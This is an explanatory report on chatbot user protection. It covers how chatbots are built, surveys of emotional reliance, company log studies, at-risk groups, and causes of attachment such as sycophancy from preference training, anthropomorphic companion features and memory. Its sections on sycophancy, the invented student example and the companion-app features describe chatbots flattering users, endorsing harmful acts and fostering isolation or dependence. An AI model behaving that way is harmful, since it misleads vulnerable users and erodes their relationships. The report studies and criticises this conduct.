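# Protecting users of large language models: vulnerability, emotional reliance and the policy response

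## Why do chatbots need their own kind of user protection?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce fluent text. People use chatbots to write code and summarise documents, and also to talk about loneliness, illness, love and suicidal thoughts. User protection here means the design choices, company policies and laws that aim to keep such conversations from harming users. It became a political question in 2025 and 2026, after reports of users who had grown dependent on a chatbot, lost touch with reality during long exchanges with one, or died by suicide. Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots*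 (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

Consumer law, media rules and medical regulation predate chatbots and fit them badly, in large part because of how companies make chatbots.

### From language model to chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the stages of building a chatbot. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is not yet a chatbot. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper.

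Post-training turns the pretrained model into a chatbot that answers users. OpenAI says it first trains the model further on ideal responses written by people, then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this description in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In the second stage, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds of reply they prefer and penalises the rest. The replies people prefer in the moment do not always serve them well. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. It later judged that this change, together with others to memory and the handling of feedback, may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The company withdrew the update.

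Post-training also determines who the user seems to be talking to. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the user is talking with something like a character in a story the model is generating. Anthropic, where the three work, is less confident that the account is complete. Whichever theory is right, the character is partly a commercial decision, and some operators sell a friend, mentor or romantic partner instead of an assistant.

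Finally, the operator, which may not be the company that trained the model, builds a product around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and access to the web. Another component, memory, stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the text that the model receives, so a reply on Friday can draw on something the user confided on Monday. The operator can change any of these parts after release.

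Nobody in this chain writes the replies. Developers can influence a model's behaviour, but JCOTS points out that even they do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message.

### The contrast with ELIZA

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum knew how his chatbot produced its replies. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following a script. He compared its method to that of a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and replies, to seem interested, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock phrase. It turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without using the meaning of "hate". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty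 remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

ELIZA's role as a therapist hid how little the program knew. A psychiatrist who hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats" appears to have a reason for asking. Users supplied the understanding that ELIZA lacked. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, traces the choice of role to Weizenbaum's search for a setting in which ignorance would not spoil the illusion of understanding.

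The illusion was fragile, though. ELIZA often gives repetitive or incoherent answers to anything outside its script, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that scripts made the limits of early systems easy to detect, while language models' long, open-ended conversations, which adapt to the user's history, make their limits harder to detect.

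Knowing that ELIZA was a machine did not stop users from being drawn in. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) gathers Weizenbaum's later recollections of a secretary who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum came to believe that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Modern chatbots can keep a conversation going much longer than ELIZA, which soon ran out of new responses.

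### General-purpose and companion chatbots

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks. They design or market companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for an ongoing personal relationship. Legislators draw the line between the two in different places, and a chatbot's category is a poor guide to how people use it.

JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of teenagers about AI companions, in which ChatGPT was the preferred "companion", at 78%. It also reports that, among people who told the UK's AI Security Institute that they used AI for emotional support, only 5% used a chatbot marketed for companionship. A six-month interview study, also cited by JCOTS, found that people often went through "relational drift", in which a conversation about a task gradually became intimate. In a 2025 statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI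 delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI said people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus.

JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features that both share. That is probably right about which products carry the risk, but less right about how much risk each kind carries. The commission itself cites a test in which companion chatbots handled adolescents' mental health emergencies much worse than general-purpose ones did.

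### One reader, in private

Rules about harmful media mostly assume that many people see the same thing. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in response to what they have just typed and often using facts they disclosed weeks before. Nobody else sees the reply, so no editor, parent or fellow user can object to it. Chatbots also reply at any hour, which no friend or therapist can match. These qualities are a large part of what makes chatbots useful, but a patient listener at three in the morning may help one user and harm another.

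Regulators have the most trouble with harm that can build up even when every reply is acceptable. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that a user's health can deteriorate without a single overtly unsafe message, as the user turns to the chatbot compulsively, loses sleep, withdraws from other people and pays attention to little else. Their evidence comes from clinical experience and published cases, which can establish that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

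In an invented example, a student in her first term away from home writes to a chatbot at one in the morning that she feels out of place. The chatbot replies that many new students feel that way and asks what the hardest part of the day was. Later that week she mentions that her flatmates have invited her to dinner, but she would rather stay in and talk to the chatbot. It answers that a quiet evening sounds reasonable and asks what is on her mind. Two weeks later she writes that her sister is annoyed that she never rings. The chatbot, which has stored her earlier complaints, replies that calls with her sister tend to leave her feeling judged and that she can ring when she is ready. By the end of term she writes that nobody else understands her, and the chatbot thanks her for her trust and says it is always there.

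Any of these replies could have come from a considerate friend. But each time the student had to choose between a person and the chatbot, the reply made the chatbot the easier choice. A friend would have noticed this pattern, or at least ended the conversation to get some sleep. The same words might be good advice for someone avoiding an abusive relative, so a list of forbidden sentences would not catch the pattern.

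In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) separate such cases by timescale. A single reply can do immediate harm, for instance by mishandling a crisis. Other harm builds up over many turns, and a checker could not flag any one of them. Over still longer periods, a system may change what a person expects of other people and how they judge their own feelings, and the person may never notice.

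### Reliance, overreliance and harm

The student's case combines several things that need separate names. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort and help managing feelings, and is not harmful in itself. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, as when someone cannot log off or lets the chatbot make important decisions. Relational harm is a bad effect that arises within or through a relationship with a chatbot, such as withdrawal from other people.

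These definitions follow Nguyen and colleagues, who had to decide when reliance becomes excessive. On factual tasks, a person relies too heavily on a system when they accept a wrong answer from it. This test does not work for comfort, which has no wrong answers, and any limit on the amount of comfort would be arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look at the quality of the reliance and treat its consequences separately. If a user tells a chatbot about a bereavement, their distress counts as relational harm only if the chatbot, or their relationship with it, caused or worsened that distress.

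They applied the scheme to 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of them, and relational harm in 10.5%. The larger figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as though it had a life of its own, neither of which is close to compulsion. Five conversations also contained about 60% of all the messages the coders marked. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any such behaviour, so someone checking messages one at a time would mostly see ordinary talk.

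Ifländer and colleagues define relational harm more broadly. They count one-sided attachment as a harm in itself, because the user brings real needs to a system that has nothing at stake. Nguyen and colleagues argue instead that attachment to a chatbot can be meaningful without undermining anyone's well-being. The narrower definition is easier to test against what happened to the user, but the broader one has the advantage of including the student's sister, who also lost something even though she never used the chatbot.

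Vulnerability is a raised chance of being harmed. It can come from a lasting trait, such as youth or a psychotic illness, or a passing situation, such as grief, a lost job or a run of sleepless nights. Testers have mostly begun with traits. Morrin and colleagues describe one tool that simulates users with depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment. They add that tests should also follow users who show no apparent psychological vulnerability at the start. This matters for law too, because a rule that sorts people when they sign up, by age for example, can cover some lasting traits but not situations that arise later, such as the death of a spouse.

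### Why the older tools fit badly

Content moderation was developed for published posts. Someone posts an item, other people report it, and a moderator or a filter judges it against a rule. Chatbot operators use filters too, and should, because a reply that encourages self-harm is dangerous on its own. Morrin and colleagues regard checks on single replies as essential for acute hazards. But the student's conversation contains no item to take down, and no bystander was there to report it. JCOTS therefore recommends that legislators target design features, such as techniques for prolonging a conversation, rather than content.

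Product warnings suit hazards that stay the same and buyers who don't know about them. Most users already know that a chatbot is not human, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. They read a notice saying so once, perhaps months before the conversation in which it would matter. The Congressional Research Service reports two objections to repeating the notice: users tire of labels and stop noticing them, and constant reminders may themselves endanger the mental health of more vulnerable people. The second objection concerns a possible effect rather than a measured one, but it is reason enough not to assume that more notices are always safer.

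Professional licensing depends on what a provider claims to be, and so do proposals to extend it to chatbots. H.R. 7985, a bill before the US Congress, would bar firms in fields such as health care, law and finance from letting a chatbot imply that it holds a professional licence. A Utah law protects what users type, but it applies to suppliers that develop chatbots for mental health purposes. The main federal rules on medical privacy apply to health care providers and other listed bodies, however sensitive the disclosure. If someone describes their panic attacks to a general-purpose chatbot just as a patient would to a therapist, the conversation may fall outside all three sets of rules because the company offered the chatbot as an assistant for everyday tasks.

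## How many people rely on chatbots emotionally, and who is most at risk?

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the survey, which reached 5,119 people. Since 49% of them used chatbots at all, roughly one chatbot user in five had sought emotional support or advice.

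Pew asked whether people "ever" used chatbots for emotional support, so someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a bad day at work counts the same as someone who talks to Replika every night. The figures measure how many people have done this at least once, not how many depend on it.

One in five adults under 30 turns to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and fewer of those over 50. Women are slightly more likely than men to do so, but men and women are equally likely to use chatbots for companionship. Few people in the survey thought chatbots had affected their happiness or relationships, for better or worse.

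A George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025 produced a much higher figure. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% use chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% do so every day. "Help to manage stress" covers more than emotional support, and might include asking for a sleep routine. But 53.6% is also more than the share of adults who used any chatbot in Pew's survey two months later, and a sample of 507 has a margin of error of only four or five points. The university probably reached unusually keen chatbot users, so Pew's larger survey is the safer guide.

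### Why estimates for teenagers run from 12% to 72%

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A few months earlier, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers of the same ages, found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month.

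The two surveys measured different things. Pew asked teenagers what they used chatbots for, while Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy group, asked whether they had used AI companions for any purpose. It defined these as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The definition included role-play with characters from a favourite show and using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. A boy who swapped jokes with a cartoon hero on Character.AI would therefore count towards the 72%, even though that isn't emotional reliance.

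Some teenagers may also have counted ordinary chatbot use, even though the questionnaire told them to leave out homework helpers. In *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, Klein (2025) reports that Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, raised this possibility. The Pew results support it, because only 64% of the teenagers McClain and colleagues surveyed had used any chatbot.

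The two surveys nearly agree on the narrower question. More than one in ten companion users told Common Sense Media that they had used an AI companion for emotional support or mental health advice. About a third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI instead of a person, which is a better reason for concern than the 72%.

Other surveys fall in between. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn, whose results appear in Education Week (2026), asked about sensitive or intimate topics. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers feelings and personal problems. The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked about emotional or mental health support, according to Florida Atlantic University's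 *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. The figures below are shares of everyone surveyed, converted where a survey reported only shares of users.

| Survey | Ages and date | What respondents had done | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, autumn 2025 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, November 2025 | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
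| Thorn, in Education Week | 9–17, 2025 | Sought guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic | 29% |
| Hinduja and Patchin, in Florida Atlantic University | 13–17 | Used a chatbot for emotional or mental health support | about 30% (49% of users) |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 9–17, March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% (37% of users) |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17, spring 2025 | Used an AI companion for any purpose | 72% |

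Broader questions mostly produce higher figures, because more teenagers will have mentioned a personal problem to a chatbot than would say they got emotional support from it. But wording can't explain all of the differences, because Hinduja and Patchin asked about much the same thing as Pew and got more than twice the figure. The surveys also recruited teenagers in different ways. Together, they suggest that somewhere between one in eight and one in three young Americans have talked to a chatbot about an emotional matter.

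Far fewer people ask chatbots for mental health advice often. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 42.8% of those who had asked for such advice did so at least monthly, which is about one in 12 of all respondents. About 1% of all respondents asked daily or almost daily. The share who had ever sought such advice is growing. It was 19.2% in 2025, up from 13.1% in a similar survey, with slightly different wording, that the same team ran a year earlier.

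Of these young people, 63.3% had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The team invited 1,727 people, of whom 58.4% took part, and those who declined may differ from those who answered.

All these surveys are American. Their percentages may not hold in countries where therapy is easier to get or where people use other chatbots.

### What companies find in their own logs

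Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but companies can look at the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in October 2025, about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also 0.15%. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

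ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around then, so the percentages amount to roughly 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, 1.2 million with heightened attachment and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania. Adding these figures would count some people more than once, since one user can show several of these signs. The figures are also uncertain because automated detection of rare conditions produces many false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, so they are best read as a snapshot of one month.

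OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment is far below the 10% of American adults who seek emotional support from chatbots because OpenAI used a much stricter criterion. It looked for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional overreliance. The surveys mostly count people who have turned to a chatbot for comfort at least once.

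These estimates show how many people a safeguard has to work for, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Suicidal thoughts are common without it. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of US high school students had considered attempting suicide. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are already in danger.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

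A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The risk to a user's beliefs was severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion, and the risk to their actions was severe if they had handed over many decisions across different parts of life. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one step of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, and it is weak evidence of how well Opus identifies rare severe cases.

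Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were less common, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

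The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have taken on a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way that seemed at odds with their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

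Claude Opus 4.5 also graded conversations for four conditions that might make users easier to sway: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependency, and a habit of treating the chatbot as an authority. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was the most common severe grade, at about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations daily.

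The potential for disempowerment generally rose with the severity of each condition. Attachment and deference to the chatbot had the strongest links with signs of actual harm. These findings suggest that a user's state matters, but the method may exaggerate how much. The same model rated both the user's condition and the chatbot's effect from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed alarming could easily score high on both.

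Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not establish why, though a change in who leaves ratings might explain it. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This is another reason for caution about training models on user ratings, which OpenAI did for the update it withdrew.

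### Which groups are at higher risk?

Neither company broke its figures down by age or diagnosis, so evidence about particular groups has to come from surveys and clinical work. A group can be at higher risk because its members rely on chatbots more, or because the same conversation does them more harm. Researchers have measured differences in reliance fairly often, but they have hardly studied whether some groups are harmed more by the same conversation.

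One reason to treat minors as vulnerable is that they are still developing. About 62.5% of mental disorders emerge before age 25, and onset peaks at 14.5 years, according to Nagata, Hur and colleagues' (2026) review of recent research, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. In adolescence, the parts of the brain that regulate behaviour are still maturing, while emotional responses are already intense. Adolescents are also working out who they are and are unusually sensitive to what their peers think of them. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always approving may therefore be especially attractive to them. A National Academy of Medicine panel reached a similar view, according to The Washington Times (2026).

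Interviews suggest that a chatbot can replace talking to a parent. *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026) describes a 15-year-old boy who had begun asking ChatGPT about health symptoms. He said that without it he would probably have asked his mother, whom he used to ask about everything. Other teenagers told Figueroa that a chatbot had helped them see a friend's or parent's point of view and kept an argument from getting worse.

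The largest survey of harm, by Hinduja and Patchin, had 3,466 American respondents aged 13 to 17. It asked about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one. Florida Atlantic University describes this figure in one place as a share of chatbot users and in another as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users, which would make it about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed.

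The 13 experiences vary greatly in seriousness. The most commonly reported, at 32.3%, was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable. About 23% felt manipulated or pressured. Between 13% and 19%, depending on the item, said a chatbot had encouraged behaviour with real consequences, ranging from unethical acts to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Even 13% would be alarming if the answers are accurate.

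However, nobody checked the answers against transcripts. A teenager may describe a clumsy joke as pressure, or fail to notice real manipulation. The number of questions also affects the total, since a list of 13 gives respondents 13 chances to say yes. When Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 in 2026 whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, 17% of chatbot users said yes. Totals are similar for the internet in general, where half of the minors in Thorn's survey reported at least one potentially harmful experience in 2025.

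Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms, including encouragement towards self-harm, more often than older teenagers did, which fits the developmental argument. Heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often than others, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found greater online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Boys also reported many of the harms more often than girls, but they were more likely to use chatbots for every personal purpose in the survey, so they may have had more opportunity to encounter harm. McBain and colleagues found that girls and young women had about twice the odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot. The evidence does not yet support treating either sex as more at risk.

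Adults did not answer the same questions, so none of this can show that a 15-year-old is more likely to come to harm than a 40-year-old. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, hints at a difference. Among the 36 cases it describes from media reports, severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. But journalists are more likely to report a child's death than an adult's, which may explain the pattern. Psychologists know enough about adolescence to expect extra risk to minors, but chatbot research has barely tested this.

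### Psychosis, depression and anxiety

People prone to psychosis have trouble checking their beliefs against reality, and a chatbot that agrees with them may remove one of their remaining checks. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. Those at higher risk were also more likely to have had exchanges that touched on paranoia, grandiose ideas or conspiracies.

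The survey shows that people at risk use chatbots more and bring them the kinds of belief that a sycophantic reply could strengthen. Because it took place at a single point in time, it can't show that chatbots made anyone worse. The evidence of worsening comes largely from case reports, which can't show how often it happens. Even so, the grounds for precaution are strongest for this group, because they use chatbots more, there is a plausible way for that use to harm them, and there are documented cases of people getting worse.

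Depression and anxiety are much more common, and researchers know more about who becomes dependent in these cases. Some of the best evidence comes from China. A study of university students there found higher levels of depression among chatbot users than among non-users. Another study found that depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. This suggests that people's reasons for using a chatbot are a better indicator of their state of mind than the number of hours they spend on it.

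Either of those results could arise because depressed people seek out chatbots or because chatbots make people depressed. A third Chinese study, which followed adolescents over time, helps to distinguish between these explanations. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. A wish to escape difficult feelings and find social connection linked the earlier symptoms to the later dependence. This is only one study, but it gives more support for treating depression and anxiety as warning signs of dependence than as results of it.

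McBain and colleagues similarly found that young Americans who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had almost twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. Many people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are therefore already in contact with a doctor who could ask about their chatbot use. Nagata and colleagues found hardly any research on chatbots and bipolar disorder, although mania is one of the conditions OpenAI tries to detect.

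### Isolated adults and older people

Lonely people use chatbots for comfort more than others do. The link is clearest among the young. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 45% of AI users aged 9 to 17 who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. A study of adults aged 18 to 59, cited by Nagata and colleagues, linked social anxiety to problematic chatbot use through loneliness and brooding. In a separate study of young adults, loneliness was associated with using AI for emotional support among men but not among women.

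There is good evidence that isolated adults rely more on chatbots. It is less certain, though reasonable to presume, that they also suffer more from it, since they have fewer chances to hear a second opinion and fewer friends who might notice a change. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the most dependent Claude users had lost their other sources of support or dismissed them as inadequate, but a single transcript can't show whether that happened before they came to rely on Claude.

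There is even less evidence on older people. Bereavement, living alone and failing memory are good reasons for concern, and only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over feel very or extremely confident using a chatbot, according to Gottfried and colleagues. But only 23% of that age group use chatbots at all, compared with 66% of adults under 30, and few use them for emotional support. For now, older people as a group are therefore less exposed than the young, though chatbot use is rising at every age. The older people who do confide in a chatbot might still be at high risk, but a survey of 5,000 adults would include too few of them to tell.

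## What makes people become attached to a chatbot?

Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: a person keeps someone close, suffers when they are apart, turns to them for comfort, and gains from them the confidence to get on with life. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, finds all four among users of companion chatbots, though the evidence for the last is tentative. In one study De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Attachment therefore seems to depend on the product and what people want from it, as well as on the underlying language model.

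### Training on human approval

Post-training rewards the replies people prefer, so a preference for agreement can turn into sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The developer uses people's choices between pairs of replies to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will like. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model tends to give those replies higher scores. Further training makes high-scoring replies more common, which strengthens the bias towards agreement.

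An idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and higher scores for agreement double its weight relative to correction. The share of agreeing replies rises to 46%. If the developer doubles β, the weight quadruples and the share reaches 63%. With the same quadrupling, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 4%, so a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before this training is much harder to make sycophantic. If raters reward correction instead, the same process makes the model less sycophantic.

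*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that, in all three, raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, they chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the reply they like better, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. But when users made false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it.

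A general human taste for flattery does not fully explain sycophancy, which also depends on who the raters are and what they are asked. But even a weak preference for flattery is enough to cause trouble if training amplifies it, and Shapira and colleagues show that it can.

Developers can also train a model to agree inappropriately without using human raters, by having a language model score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on criteria that stressed values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that downplayed those values.

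### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Another language model judged the replies, and the study counted endorsements as a share of those that explicitly took a side.

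On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more on average. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong, although forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

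The article's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, is about the average of these three results, so it probably means 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase of 49%. Many replies also took no side. For the harmful statements, the typical model took a side in about 1,400 of 6,560 cases, so an affirmation rate of 47% means it affirmed the user in roughly one in ten replies overall, which is still a lot of support for acts such as forgery.

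Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which most people would think they were in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

Participants who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. The smallest of these effects, from the most realistic experiment, is about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of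 those who had received sycophantic ones. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

The more important result for attachment is that people liked the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. However, the experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so part of that 13% may come from people avoiding a critic. An intention to return after one exchange is also much weaker than an emotional bond. Still, the experiments show that a company guided by its users' satisfaction has little reason to remove the flattery.

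### Seeming to have feelings

Anthropomorphic design means features that make a chatbot seem like a person. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) and recorded 171 such features. More than a third implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or desires. About a quarter presented the character as able to act in the physical world, for example by proposing to go out for coffee. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Characters often expressed closeness or longing almost from the first message.

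A chatbot character that seems to understand its users gives them comfort. De Freitas argues that a character that also seems to suffer gives them a second reason to stay, because people are disposed to look after anyone who appears vulnerable. Someone who feels fine and doesn't need comfort may stay because the companion has told them it is lonely. Some suggestive evidence supports this theory, and De Freitas proposes experiments that could test it.

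How human a chatbot seems also depends on the user. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people who began a three-week trial of Replika wanting company or someone to talk to came to see it as more humanlike (a moderate correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start made no difference. The wish to connect may matter more than loneliness in leading people to see a chatbot as humanlike.

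A friendly tone on its own seems to do little. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, mechanical one, and found no significant difference in people's intention to return. But their participants read only one reply, so we can't infer from this study the effect of a companion with a name, a face and months of shared history, which is a much stronger exposure.

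### Memory and growing self-disclosure

Human friendships usually deepen as people gradually tell each other more. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 12-week study of 28 new Replika users whose relationships with the app developed in the same way. They also cite an experiment in which 118 people held seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates large language models. Those participants liked the chatbot less and told it less as time went on. The Replika users had chosen their chatbot, whereas the Mitsuku participants were told to talk to theirs, so memory and better conversation may not explain the difference in results.

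Companion apps encourage users to share personal information and then charge them for access to the app's memories of it. Replika opens with a long questionnaire that covers mental health, and Rauh and colleagues thought that some of its diary entries steered users towards more personal subjects. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, but users who clicked to see them were shown an offer to upgrade. The more a person has confided, the more they lose by leaving, since a new chatbot would know nothing about them.

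Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Long impersonal text slightly lowered it, so the amount of text was not the cause. This suggests a loop in which users confide in a chatbot, get more agreeable replies, and so confide more. However, the tests used invented users and single questions, so they could show only that personal information makes replies more agreeable.

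### Constant availability

De Freitas compares chatbots with other things people become attached to. A treasured object is always there but can't respond. A celebrity seems to have a rich inner life but doesn't know the fan. Friends respond, but they aren't always available, they sometimes criticise, and they have problems of their own. A companion chatbot responds at any hour, rarely judges, and nearly always validates what the user feels.

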